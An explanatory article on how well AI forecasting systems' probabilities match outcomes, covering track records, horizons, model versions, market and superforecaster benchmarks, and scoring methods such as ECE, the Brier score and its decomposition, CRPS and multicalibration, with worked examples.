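# Calibration of forecasts from AI systems

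## What it means for an AI system's forecast to be calibrated

An AI forecasting system takes a question about a future event and returns a probability that the event will happen. Most current systems consist of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and software that lets the model search for news. Calibration is how closely the system's probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events that a calibrated system rates at 80%, about 80% happen.

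In the summer of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander tried out a system built by FutureSearch. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and he asked the system how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the system produced a forecast of 7% in five minutes, at a cost of $8, and cited 212 sources. Its rationale was that several difficult things would all have to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research had failed against them. Under the project's own plan, products would take at least five to seven years to reach the market, and the system predicted that few people would keep using a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness.

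The outcome alone cannot justify 7% over 2% or 20%, since all three allow for colds halving or not halving. Alexander looked for agreement with other forecasts. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and an experienced human forecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how the ambiguous wording was read. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because all three could draw on the same public record and would share its mistakes. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, traced a failure of this sort in agents built on eight recent language models. Published box-office forecasts had overestimated a film's opening, and the agents found that consensus in their searches and adopted it.

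A forecast is better supported when the system has a track record, meaning past forecasts that were fixed before anyone knew the outcomes and can now be scored against them. Suppose a system gave each of 200 past events a 7% chance. If about 14 happened, its 7% forecasts were well calibrated. If 40 happened, events it gave a 7% chance in practice happened 20% of the time. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of forecasts, and it supports a single forecast only if that forecast plausibly belongs to the collection.

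FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* reports that the company's agent placed first of 163 bots in a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, and ahead of the median expert human on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters. Whether this record is a reason to trust the 7% forecast depends on the subjects and types of question it covers. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, lists typical ForecastBench questions, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month's time or whether a measure of expected inflation will rise over a year. These questions don't much resemble one about a philanthropic campaign against the cold.

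Calibration also depends on the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the outcome. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) sets horizons from seven days to ten years for the questions it generates from public datasets. The first round dates from July 2024, so by December 2026 only the horizons of up to one year had passed. The first three-year horizons end in July 2027. A fourteen-year forecast would exceed the longest horizon.

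Without a relevant record, a forecaster can still start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given class happen. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system whose model is instructed to start from the share of past mergers that went through and then weigh the details of the deal at hand. The class is easy to choose there because mergers are common and much alike, but it is hard to choose for the cold question. Attempts at a cold vaccine have a success rate of zero, while campaigns against infectious disease in general have done better, and no rule determines which class to use. The system's output also included a further problem, which is that the United States does not routinely count colds across the population, so the question may never be settled.

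### The stated probability and the confidence behind it

The stated probability is the chance that a forecaster gives for an event, while confidence in that probability is how well supported it is. The difference is clearest at 50%. A sensible forecaster gives heads a 50% chance both for a coin that has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses and for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, but the probability for the first coin is better supported.

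Two forecasters each put the chance of heads at 50%, one for a coin that has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses and the other for an untested bent coin. Each coin then lands heads ten times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability starting from ignorance, puts the chance of heads at (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses. The estimate for the bent coin rises to 11/12, or about 92%. The estimate for the well-tested coin rises only to 5,011/10,012, or about 50.05%, because the earlier tosses gave that forecaster good reason to stay near 50%.

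In tests of AI forecasters, a 50% forecast can stand in for a missing answer. Karger and colleagues call 0.5 an "uninformed" forecast and enter it when a system returns no answer to a dataset question. In the score file, it looks the same as a considered judgment that the event is as likely as not.

Two forecasts of 7% can also differ in how well supported they are. An insurer with a million policies might have good reason to stand by a 7% probability of a claim. The 7% forecast for colds rests on an argument about virology, money and people's habits, and a single good trial result could overturn it. Calibration measures do not capture this difference directly because they only compare stated probabilities with outcomes. To convey it, a system has to report something besides the probability.

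### How an AI system arrives at a number

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that maps a question *q* and a body of evidence *E* to a probability *p*, written (*q*, *E*) → *p*. Most of the work is assembling *E*. An agent, which is a language model that can use tools, searches repeatedly, using the results of each search to choose the next query. It then reasons over what it has found and gives a probability.

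Searching improves forecasts on average. On ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues found that it lowered the Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, from 0.123 to 0.114. Wang and colleagues found that search helped all eight of their models on average, though its effect varied widely from question to question. On 41 of 287 questions, the models did worse than a constant 50% forecast without search and better with it, while on 11 the reverse was true. On another 76, they did worse than the constant forecast with or without search.

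A single run of such a system is unstable. Alur and colleagues attribute this to missed information, runs that fix on the wrong base rate, and the randomness in how language models produce text. Builders respond by running the system several times and combining the answers. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI averages eight forecasts from its model. The merger system takes the median of five. FutureSearch has published a pipeline for market questions in which six research agents each take one part of the job. One looks only for base rates, another argues for "yes", and another argues for "no". Three model runs then each give a probability, and the median becomes the forecast.

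The choice between mean and median matters when one run is far from the others. If five runs return 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the mean is 11.2% and the median is 7%. When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read all the forecasts and settle on a final one, it gave too much weight to the outliers and did worse than a plain average. In their finished system, a supervising agent looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches again on those, and the result is then adjusted with a statistical formula. Combining forecasts is now common. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by Metaculus, reports that 86% of the winners in its autumn 2025 bot tournament did so in some form.

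Averaging several runs reduces the noise between them but not an error they all share. Ten runs that draw on the same mistaken article, for example, may agree closely and all be wrong, so close agreement is poor evidence of confidence in the sense above.

### Knowledge cutoffs and new versions

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Alur and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which has a stated cutoff of 31 May 2024. Without search, it had to answer any question about 2025 from what the world looked like in the spring of 2024. Search narrows the gap, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that a bot will still lose accuracy as its training data ages if its builder never replaces the underlying model.

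A model's stated training cutoff is only approximate. Developers usually estimate it from the dates of the main training text, as Karger and colleagues point out, and later stages of training can add newer facts. This matters for tests that use past events, because a model whose training data included the outcome is recalling it rather than forecasting it.

Builders have good reason to move to newer models, but each time they do, they lose some of their evidence of calibration. A pipeline with a new model is a new forecaster with no track record, even if the prompts and search tools stay the same. ForecastBench waits 50 days after a model's first forecasts before ranking it, because its organisers found that they need about that long to estimate performance reliably. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October. Even then the record is short, because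 only the seven-day and thirty-day dataset questions can come due within 50 days.

A model's calibration record may not apply to its next version. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was about 6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5. Similar accuracy therefore does not guarantee similar calibration. The two models come from different companies, so the result is only indirect evidence about successive versions of one model.

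### Markets and skilled humans as comparisons

A success rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were. For example, a forecaster who correctly predicts that the sun will rise each morning has shown no skill. Evaluators therefore compare AI systems with other forecasters on the same questions, and two comparisons are the most common.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the implied probability of the event is roughly 30%. Prices respond quickly to news. Alur and colleagues describe a market on whether xAI would release its model Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On 27 June that year, Elon Musk announced a release for just after 4 July, and the implied probability jumped to between 95% and 99%.

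The market price is hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 scored worse than the market price supplied with the questions. None had clearly beaten it after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The price is also easy to copy. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5, which received market prices in its prompt, returned exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions. A good score obtained by copying reflects the market's accuracy, and a forecaster has no price to copy on a question that nobody trades. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions.

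The other comparison is with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. They are rare and forecast much better than the public. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the median superforecaster forecast had a Brier score of 0.111, against 0.145 for the median of a public survey. But Alur and colleagues add that skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another, so superforecasters may be a strong standard only in the domains where they have done well. The standard can also become outdated: the ForecastBench comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, and the superforecasting company Good Judgment objects to this in *Not So Fast*.

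In late 2026, the best AI forecasters are roughly level with the best humans on conventional questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten Metaculus professionals outperformed the ten best bots, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. The AI forecasters' skill is weaker or unproven on other kinds of question, such as what would happen if a given policy came into force.

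### What to ask of a particular forecast

Someone who has to act on the 7% first needs to know whether the system's track record covers that kind of question, and it is best to decide this before seeing the number. Alexander also asked for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement was spending heavily on. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He concluded that the question was outside what such systems are probably good at, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time their forecasts seriously challenged his views. He may well have been right about the scope. By his account, the systems have a real pattern of underestimating progress in AI, including a 5% forecast in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it did. One such miss proves little, since about one in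 twenty events forecast at 5% should happen, but repeated misses in the same direction on the same subject are harder to dismiss.

A forecast can also rest on outdated evidence. The 7% figure dates from the summer of 2026, and a trial's success or failure would make it out of date. A forecast can even be out of date on the day it appears. Wang and colleagues found that several models relied on a launch window relayed on social media when a newer official statement was available.

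A system may have no track record that fits a question, such as whether colds will have halved by 2040. Answering 50% would be a strange way to express ignorance, because it would treat a halving as an even bet after fifty years of failed vaccine research. But if the system gives 7% without comment, readers may trust that number as much as its forecast of next month's inflation, which has a track record behind it.

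## How calibration is scored

Most methods for scoring probabilities come from weather forecasting, where a forecaster may make hundreds of forecasts a year and learns each outcome within days. They apply unchanged to AI systems. Suppose that a system made forecasts on 100 questions, all now settled, and only ever stated one of three probabilities:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
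|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

In all three groups the stated probability was further from 50% than the observed frequency, so the system was overconfident.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Meteorologists call a plot of observed frequency against stated probability a reliability diagram. To draw one, Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, takes all the days on which the stated probability of rain was close to some value, finds the proportion on which it rained, and repeats this for other values. If the points follow the diagonal, the forecaster is well calibrated. The example system has one point above the diagonal, at 10% stated and 16% observed, and two points below it. A careful diagram also gives the number of forecasts behind each point, because a point based on five forecasts can miss the diagonal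 by chance.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early check of this kind, a table of 85 rain forecasts. It rained on 7% of the occasions when the forecaster gave less than a 20% chance of rain, and on only half of the occasions when he gave 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his probability scale.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance of the forecasts from the diagonal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, a study of forecasting with language models, use the standard formula:

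ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |pₖ − fₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k, N is the total, pₖ is the group's mean stated probability and fₖ is its observed frequency. For the example system, the sum is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08, so its probabilities were off by 8 percentage points on average. The calibration gaps that Wang and colleagues found for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are averages of this kind.

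Real systems state many different probabilities, so the evaluator has to group them into ranges, or bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. If all 100 forecasts in the example go into one bin, the mean forecast is 41%, the observed frequency is 39%, and the ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.02. Splitting the forecasts into two bins at 70% also gives an ECE of 0.02. The lower bin then holds 80 forecasts with a mean of 28.75%, and 23 of the 80 events happened, which is also 28.75%. Both groups in that bin were miscalibrated, but their errors cancel, so the bin's gap is zero.

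Very narrow bins distort the result the other way. If the 100 forecasts all differed slightly and each had its own bin, each gap would be the distance between a forecast and its outcome, 0 or 1, and the ECE would be about 0.32. By that method, someone who gives each toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has an error of 0.5, though no honest forecaster could do better. Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same bins, and preferably the same questions. Some evaluators choose bins with equal numbers of forecasts instead of equal widths, and some report the largest gap in any bin. Liu and colleagues use both alternatives alongside ECE, which makes it easier to spot a choice of bins that makes the error look small.

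### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known, and the forecaster's score is the average penalty. Brier wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their opinions. He complained that, under the scores then in use, it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to predict the weather.

His solution, now called the Brier score, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the example, each of the 8 events that happened after a 10% forecast adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the total, and each of the 42 that did not happen adds 0.1² = 0.01. The squared errors for all 100 forecasts, including the other two groups, add up to 18.1, so the Brier score is 0.181. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is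 always certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so scores in his paper are twice as large as modern ones.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but states p. The expected penalty is

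q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. Absolute error, by contrast, is improper. Someone who believes 70% and states p has an expected absolute error of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 1, so this rule rewards rounding 70% up to 100%. Brier wrote that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" by trying such rounding under the Brier score.

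The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event does not happen, raising the forecast from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6, and a forecast of 100% makes the logarithmic penalty infinite. If the example system had said 100% instead of 90% on its last 20 questions, its Brier score would have gone from 0.181 to 0.187, and its logarithmic score from 0.55 to infinity.

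The logarithmic score's harshness suits some uses better than others. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, write that the score has many desirable properties but lacks robustness, since a few bad forecasts can dominate the average. The score is popular for training. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, use it under its machine-learning name, binary cross-entropy, to train a small language model that corrects the forecasts of larger ones. They evaluate the result with the Brier score and ECE, among other measures.

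The choice of scoring rule matters less for judging calibration than for ranking forecasters. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, proved that if a forecaster's miscalibration shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper score, a class that excludes the logarithmic score. They also constructed two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another bounded proper score. A narrow lead on one score is therefore weak evidence that a system is better for every purpose.

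### What the Brier score is made of

A Brier score of 0.181 could come from a forecaster who separates likely from unlikely events well but states the wrong numbers, or from one who states the right numbers and separates events poorly. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into parts that distinguish the two. His derivation was long, but the identity used above for proper scores makes it short. In group k, where every forecast is pₖ and the observed frequency is fₖ, the mean squared error is

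(pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).

This is the same identity with fₖ in place of the belief q. The term fₖ(1 − fₖ) is the variance of the outcomes inside the group. Now let r be the base rate over all N questions. The variance of all the outcomes, r(1 − r), equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between them, which is Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − r)². Averaging the squared error over the groups and substituting gives

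Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − r)² + r(1 − r),

or, in words, miscalibration minus discrimination plus outcome variance. Murphy's names for them were reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The word "reliability" is a trap, since a large value means poor calibration.

In the example 39 of 100 events happened, so r = 0.39:

| Group | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
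| 10% | 0.5 × 0.06² = 0.0018 | 0.5 × 0.23² = 0.0265 |
| 60% | 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0030 | 0.3 × 0.11² = 0.0036 |
| 90% | 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.0020 | 0.2 × 0.41² = 0.0336 |
| Total | 0.0068 | 0.0637 |

The outcome variance is 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.2379, and 0.0068 − 0.0637 + 0.2379 = 0.181, as before.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert explains the terms by comparing the forecaster with two imaginary ones. One always states the base rate, 39%, and scores 0.2379. The other sorts the questions into the same groups as the system but states each group's observed frequency, 16%, 50% or 80%, and scores 0.1742. Stating the wrong probabilities worsened the system's score by 0.0068, while its sorting improved the score by 0.0637, more than nine times as much.

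The two parts also differ in how easy they are to improve. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical adjustment can in principle always correct calibration but cannot add discrimination. Relabelling the 10% forecasts as 16% doesn't show which 8 of the 50 events will happen. The figure of 0.1742 also depends on frequencies that nobody knew in advance. Bröcker shows in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* that such calculations on a finite sample overstate what recalibration could achieve.

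Bröcker (2008) showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every proper score can be split in the same way. Binning causes problems for this split, as it does for ECE. If a system states many different probabilities and the evaluator replaces them with bin averages, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the system's Brier score. Siegert solves this by calculating each term as a difference between two whole scores, as in the comparison with the imaginary forecasters.

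Since ECE ignores discrimination, it can improve while the Brier score gets worse. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its ECE fell from 0.200 to 0.174, but its Brier score rose from 0.232 to 0.249. On a different question set, step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the ECE and slightly lowered the Brier score. On both sets, the choice of measure determines whether step-by-step reasoning appears to help or hurt.

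Many AI studies, including Dai and colleagues', report discrimination separately as the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that the system gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. The example system's AUC is 0.78, and a constant forecast's is 0.5. AUC does not depend on calibration, so dividing all the system's probabilities by ten would leave its AUC at 0.78.

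### Skill scores

Brier scores from different question sets are hard to compare because they depend partly on outcome variance, which is a property of the questions. Someone who always states the base rate scores 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.09 when one in ten happens. A Brier score of 0.10 would be excellent on the first set but worse than this no-skill strategy on the second. The ForecastBench scores of superforecasters and the public can be compared because they come from the same questions.

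A skill score corrects for this by measuring the improvement over a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score).

Compared with a constant forecast of 39%, the example system's skill is 1 − 0.181/0.2379, or about 24%. Brier illustrated his paper with ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster's skill was about 55%. That comparison is slightly unfair to the forecaster, as Brier noted, because nobody could have known beforehand that it would rain three times. A constant forecast of 20%, based on long-run records, would have scored 0.44.

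More often the reference is too weak. Siegert recommends using whatever forecast people would use if they did not have the one being tested, which may draw on trends or recent values as well as the base rate. For an AI system forecasting questions traded on a prediction market, the natural reference is the market price. A system can show no skill against that price even if it has considerable skill against the base rate.

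### Scores for numerical forecasts

Some questions ask for a number, such as next year's inflation rate, and a forecaster can answer with an interval or a whole probability distribution. Dawid extends calibration to intervals. If a forecaster gives many 75% intervals, about 75% of them should contain the actual value. The proportion that do is called coverage. A forecaster can cheat to get about 75% coverage, without learning anything about the quantity, by giving an absurdly wide interval three times out of four and an absurdly narrow one the fourth time.

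A forecast distribution can be checked more fully with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If a forecast gave a 30% chance to inflation of 2.4% or less, and inflation turned out to be 2.4%, the PIT value is 0.3. Over many calibrated forecasts, the histogram of PIT values is flat between 0 and 1. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a U shape usually suggests that the distributions are too narrow, with too many outcomes at the extremes, while a hump in the middle usually suggests that they are too wide, and a slope usually suggests bias in one direction.

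A flat histogram is still not proof of a good forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which nature drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters competed:

- The ideal forecaster knew μ and stated the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignored μ and always stated the overall distribution of outcomes, the numerical counterpart of a base rate.
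- The "unfocused" forecaster mixed the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random.
- "Hamill's forecaster", after the meteorologist who devised it, handed each forecast to one of three students, all of them biased in different ways.

All four had nearly flat PIT histograms and nearly perfect coverage:

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Average CRPS |
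|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The last column, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), does tell them apart. A forecast distribution implies a probability for every yes-or-no question of the form "will the value be at most z?", and each of those has a Brier penalty. The CRPS adds up the penalties over all z. An equivalent formula is easier to calculate by hand:

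CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where x is the actual value, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E means the average. The formula charges a forecast for its distance from the actual value and gives back half its own spread. As a result, an honest spread costs less than false precision on average, but unnecessary width still costs something.

For example, suppose inflation comes out at 3.5%. A forecast that gave equal chances to 2%, 3% and 4% has a CRPS of 0.83 − 0.44 = 0.39 percentage points. One that gave equal chances to 0%, 3% and 6% scores 2.17 − 1.33, or about 0.83. A forecast of 3% with no spread has a CRPS equal to its absolute error, 0.5. The CRPS is strictly proper, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), which means forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true belief.

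Skill scores work here too, and they depend on the reference forecast. Siegert analysed 27 years of European summer temperature forecasts, which had a CRPS of 0.138 degrees. Their skill was about 36% relative to the historical distribution of summer temperatures (CRPS 0.215) and about 23% relative to a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature (CRPS 0.179).

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

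The climatological forecaster shows that a forecaster can be calibrated and still say nothing useful about particular cases. Likewise, in the example of 100 yes-or-no questions, someone who said 39% every time would have no miscalibration and no discrimination. That forecaster would need a good estimate of the base rate, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without even knowing the base rate.

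Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses whether it rains. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses, because Nature can work out each forecast in advance. Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is at least 50 percentage points away from the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. Oakes (1985) gave a version in which Nature sets the chance of rain by a formula that never agrees with the forecast. But a forecaster who picks each forecast partly at random can win. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that Nature may see all the past forecasts but not the result of the forecaster's next random draw.

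Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that a forecaster can be approximately calibrated with no knowledge of meteorology, using only a record of earlier forecasts and outcomes. The proof restricts forecasts to a grid of k + 1 values: 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. It first assumes that the forecaster knows Nature's strategy, which may be random, but not how the random draws will turn out. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest grid value, which keeps the expected miscalibration to at most 1/k over a long enough run. The proof then drops the assumption that the forecaster knows Nature's strategy. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, guarantees that the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that does as well against every strategy Nature could choose. A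 finer grid brings the miscalibration as close to zero as one likes.

A forecaster with no knowledge can also pass stricter tests of this type. Checking calibration separately on even-numbered days, or on days after rain, does expose simple tricks. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who applies Laplace's rule of succession to the rain record. If the share of rainy days settles to a stable value, this forecaster ends up calibrated overall, even where rain tends to follow rain, and only a separate check of the days after rain reveals the mistake. However, Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests of a single forecaster that end after a finite number of forecasts and that anyone who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass. For every such test, some randomised strategy passes with the same high probability without any knowledge.

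Assurances of good calibration derived from an AI system's own probabilities add no evidence to its track record. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, and who learns from each outcome before the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however much evidence there is against it. Dawid considered this a serious problem for the theory of rational belief, because no realistic forecaster is so sure.

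These theorems are a poor guide to how AI systems behave. A language model is unlikely to be randomising against a calibration test, and the strategy would not work if the model made all its forecasts on the same day, because it would have no earlier outcomes to learn from. The practical danger is that a system looks calibrated because its forecasts stay close to base rates. The theorems do show that a good calibration result by itself is not evidence of knowledge.

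Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as calibration allows. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, so a narrow interval is sharper than a wide one, and 95% is sharper than 60%. Because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, anyone can achieve it by stating narrow intervals, and it's worthless without calibration. Among equally well-calibrated forecasters, the sharper one is more useful. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals were about 30% narrower than the climatological forecaster's, with almost the same coverage.

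A proper score determines how much miscalibration a gain in sharpness can offset. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days, always correctly, and has a Brier score of 0. Another says 50% every day, is just as well calibrated, and scores 0.25. A third says 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones. The third is badly miscalibrated, because it always rains after a forecast of 75%, but scores 0.0625, far better than the second. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

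Foster and Hart's later paper still gives a practical reason to want calibration. Suppose that before each event in the example, a user could pay 55 cents to insure against a loss of $1. A user who took the forecasts at face value would buy insurance at 60% and 90% but not at 10%. The 30 policies bought at 60% would cost $16.50, but the losses came to only $15. The user's choices in the other two groups would be right, so the miscalibration would cost $1.50 over 100 decisions. Foster and Hart prove that for any such decision, the miscalibration term of the matching proper score equals what the user loses by taking the stated probabilities at face value instead of making the best fixed choice for each forecast value. A calibrated system can still leave a user poorly informed, but the user can't gain by applying a fixed adjustment to each forecast value.

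Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster's proper score can't be judged in absolute terms without knowing how predictable the events were. Proper scores are therefore good for comparing forecasters but not for validating one on its own. Foster and Vohra cite a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that can identify which of two forecasters is informed without prior knowledge of the true probabilities. The test assumes that one of them is informed, and if neither is, it can still produce a winner.

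## How much a track record can prove, by subject and by horizon

The system that made 100 forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90% had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8 percentage points, but part of that could be bad luck. A perfectly calibrated system with the same number of forecasts at each level would have an ECE of about 5 points on average, because the observed frequency in a small group rarely equals the true one.

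A calibration figure is an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an AI evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the score as an estimate of how the system would do on all of them. On this view, a claim of calibration covers only the kinds of question that the sample represents. The assumption of random sampling favors forecasting systems, because users care about future questions, which nobody can sample.

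### Errors that pooling hides

Suppose a system gives an 80% chance to each of 200 events, 100 of them due within a month and 100 due in a year. If 90 of the short-range events and 70 of the long-range events happen, the forecasts were 10 points too low at short range and 10 points too high at long range. Neither error shows in the pooled record, which looks perfect because 160 of the 200 events happened, exactly 80%.

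The pooled Brier score is 0.16. A forecaster who said 90% for the short-range events and 70% for the long-range ones would have scored 0.15. Murphy's decomposition of the pooled record puts miscalibration at zero, so the extra 0.01 looks like a lack of discrimination. The errors in the stated probabilities show up only when the two horizons are scored separately.

The system's perfect overall calibration also depends on the mix of short-range and long-range questions. If 150 of next year's 200 questions are long-range and nothing else changes, only 75% of the events rated at 80% will happen. The system would seem to have become overconfident, even though its calibration at each horizon had not changed.

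Prediction markets show the same problem on a large scale. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades on Polymarket and the American exchange Kalshi. For each subject and horizon, Le fitted a line relating the log-odds of the outcome to the log-odds of the price, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If prices have no overall bias towards "yes" or "no", a slope of 1 means they match frequencies. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

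On Kalshi, the slope for political contracts between two days and a week from closing was 1.83, implying that a contract trading at 70 cents had about an 83% chance of paying out. Weather contracts had a slope of 0.69 in their last hour and 1.37 more than a month before closing, so the direction of the error changed with the horizon.

Splitting a track record by subject and horizon may not be enough to show whether forecasts are calibrated. Political contracts one to three hours from closing had an overall slope of 0.93, which looks close to calibrated, but that figure combined errors in opposite directions. Le found that the slope was 1.81 for contracts on the Electoral College, 1.08 for those on the Trump administration (63% of the trades), and slightly negative for a small, thinly traded set on the Biden administration.

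### Calibration within groups

The natural response is to require calibration within each group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed this idea out of concern for fairness. Their example is a lender that predicts whether people will repay. The lender is calibrated on a group S, within a tolerance α, if for every predicted probability v, the average true probability among the members of S who receive v is within α of v. The definition makes some allowance for values that few members receive.

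A predictor that is calibrated on a group can still harm some of its members. For example, a lender could assign every member of a poor community the community's average repayment rate. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated on the community, but would underrate the members who are more likely than average to repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore define a predictor as multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is calibrated on every group, including groups that overlap. For a forecasting system, the collection might include economic questions, questions due in more than six months, and economic questions due in more than six months.

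Calibration can't be required on every possible group of events. An auditor who already knows the outcomes can always find a group that happened more often than the system predicted, and the difference may be due to chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the first city complains that the forecast chance of rain was too high on the two dry days, but nobody could have known in advance which days those would be. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that someone could have identified from the information available at the time. This rule allows a group such as questions about elections but excludes questions chosen because their outcomes were surprising.

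Splitting a track record into finer groups also leaves fewer forecasts in each group. Five subjects, four horizons and ten probability bins make 200 cells, so a record of 200 forecasts would average one per cell, far too few to check calibration.

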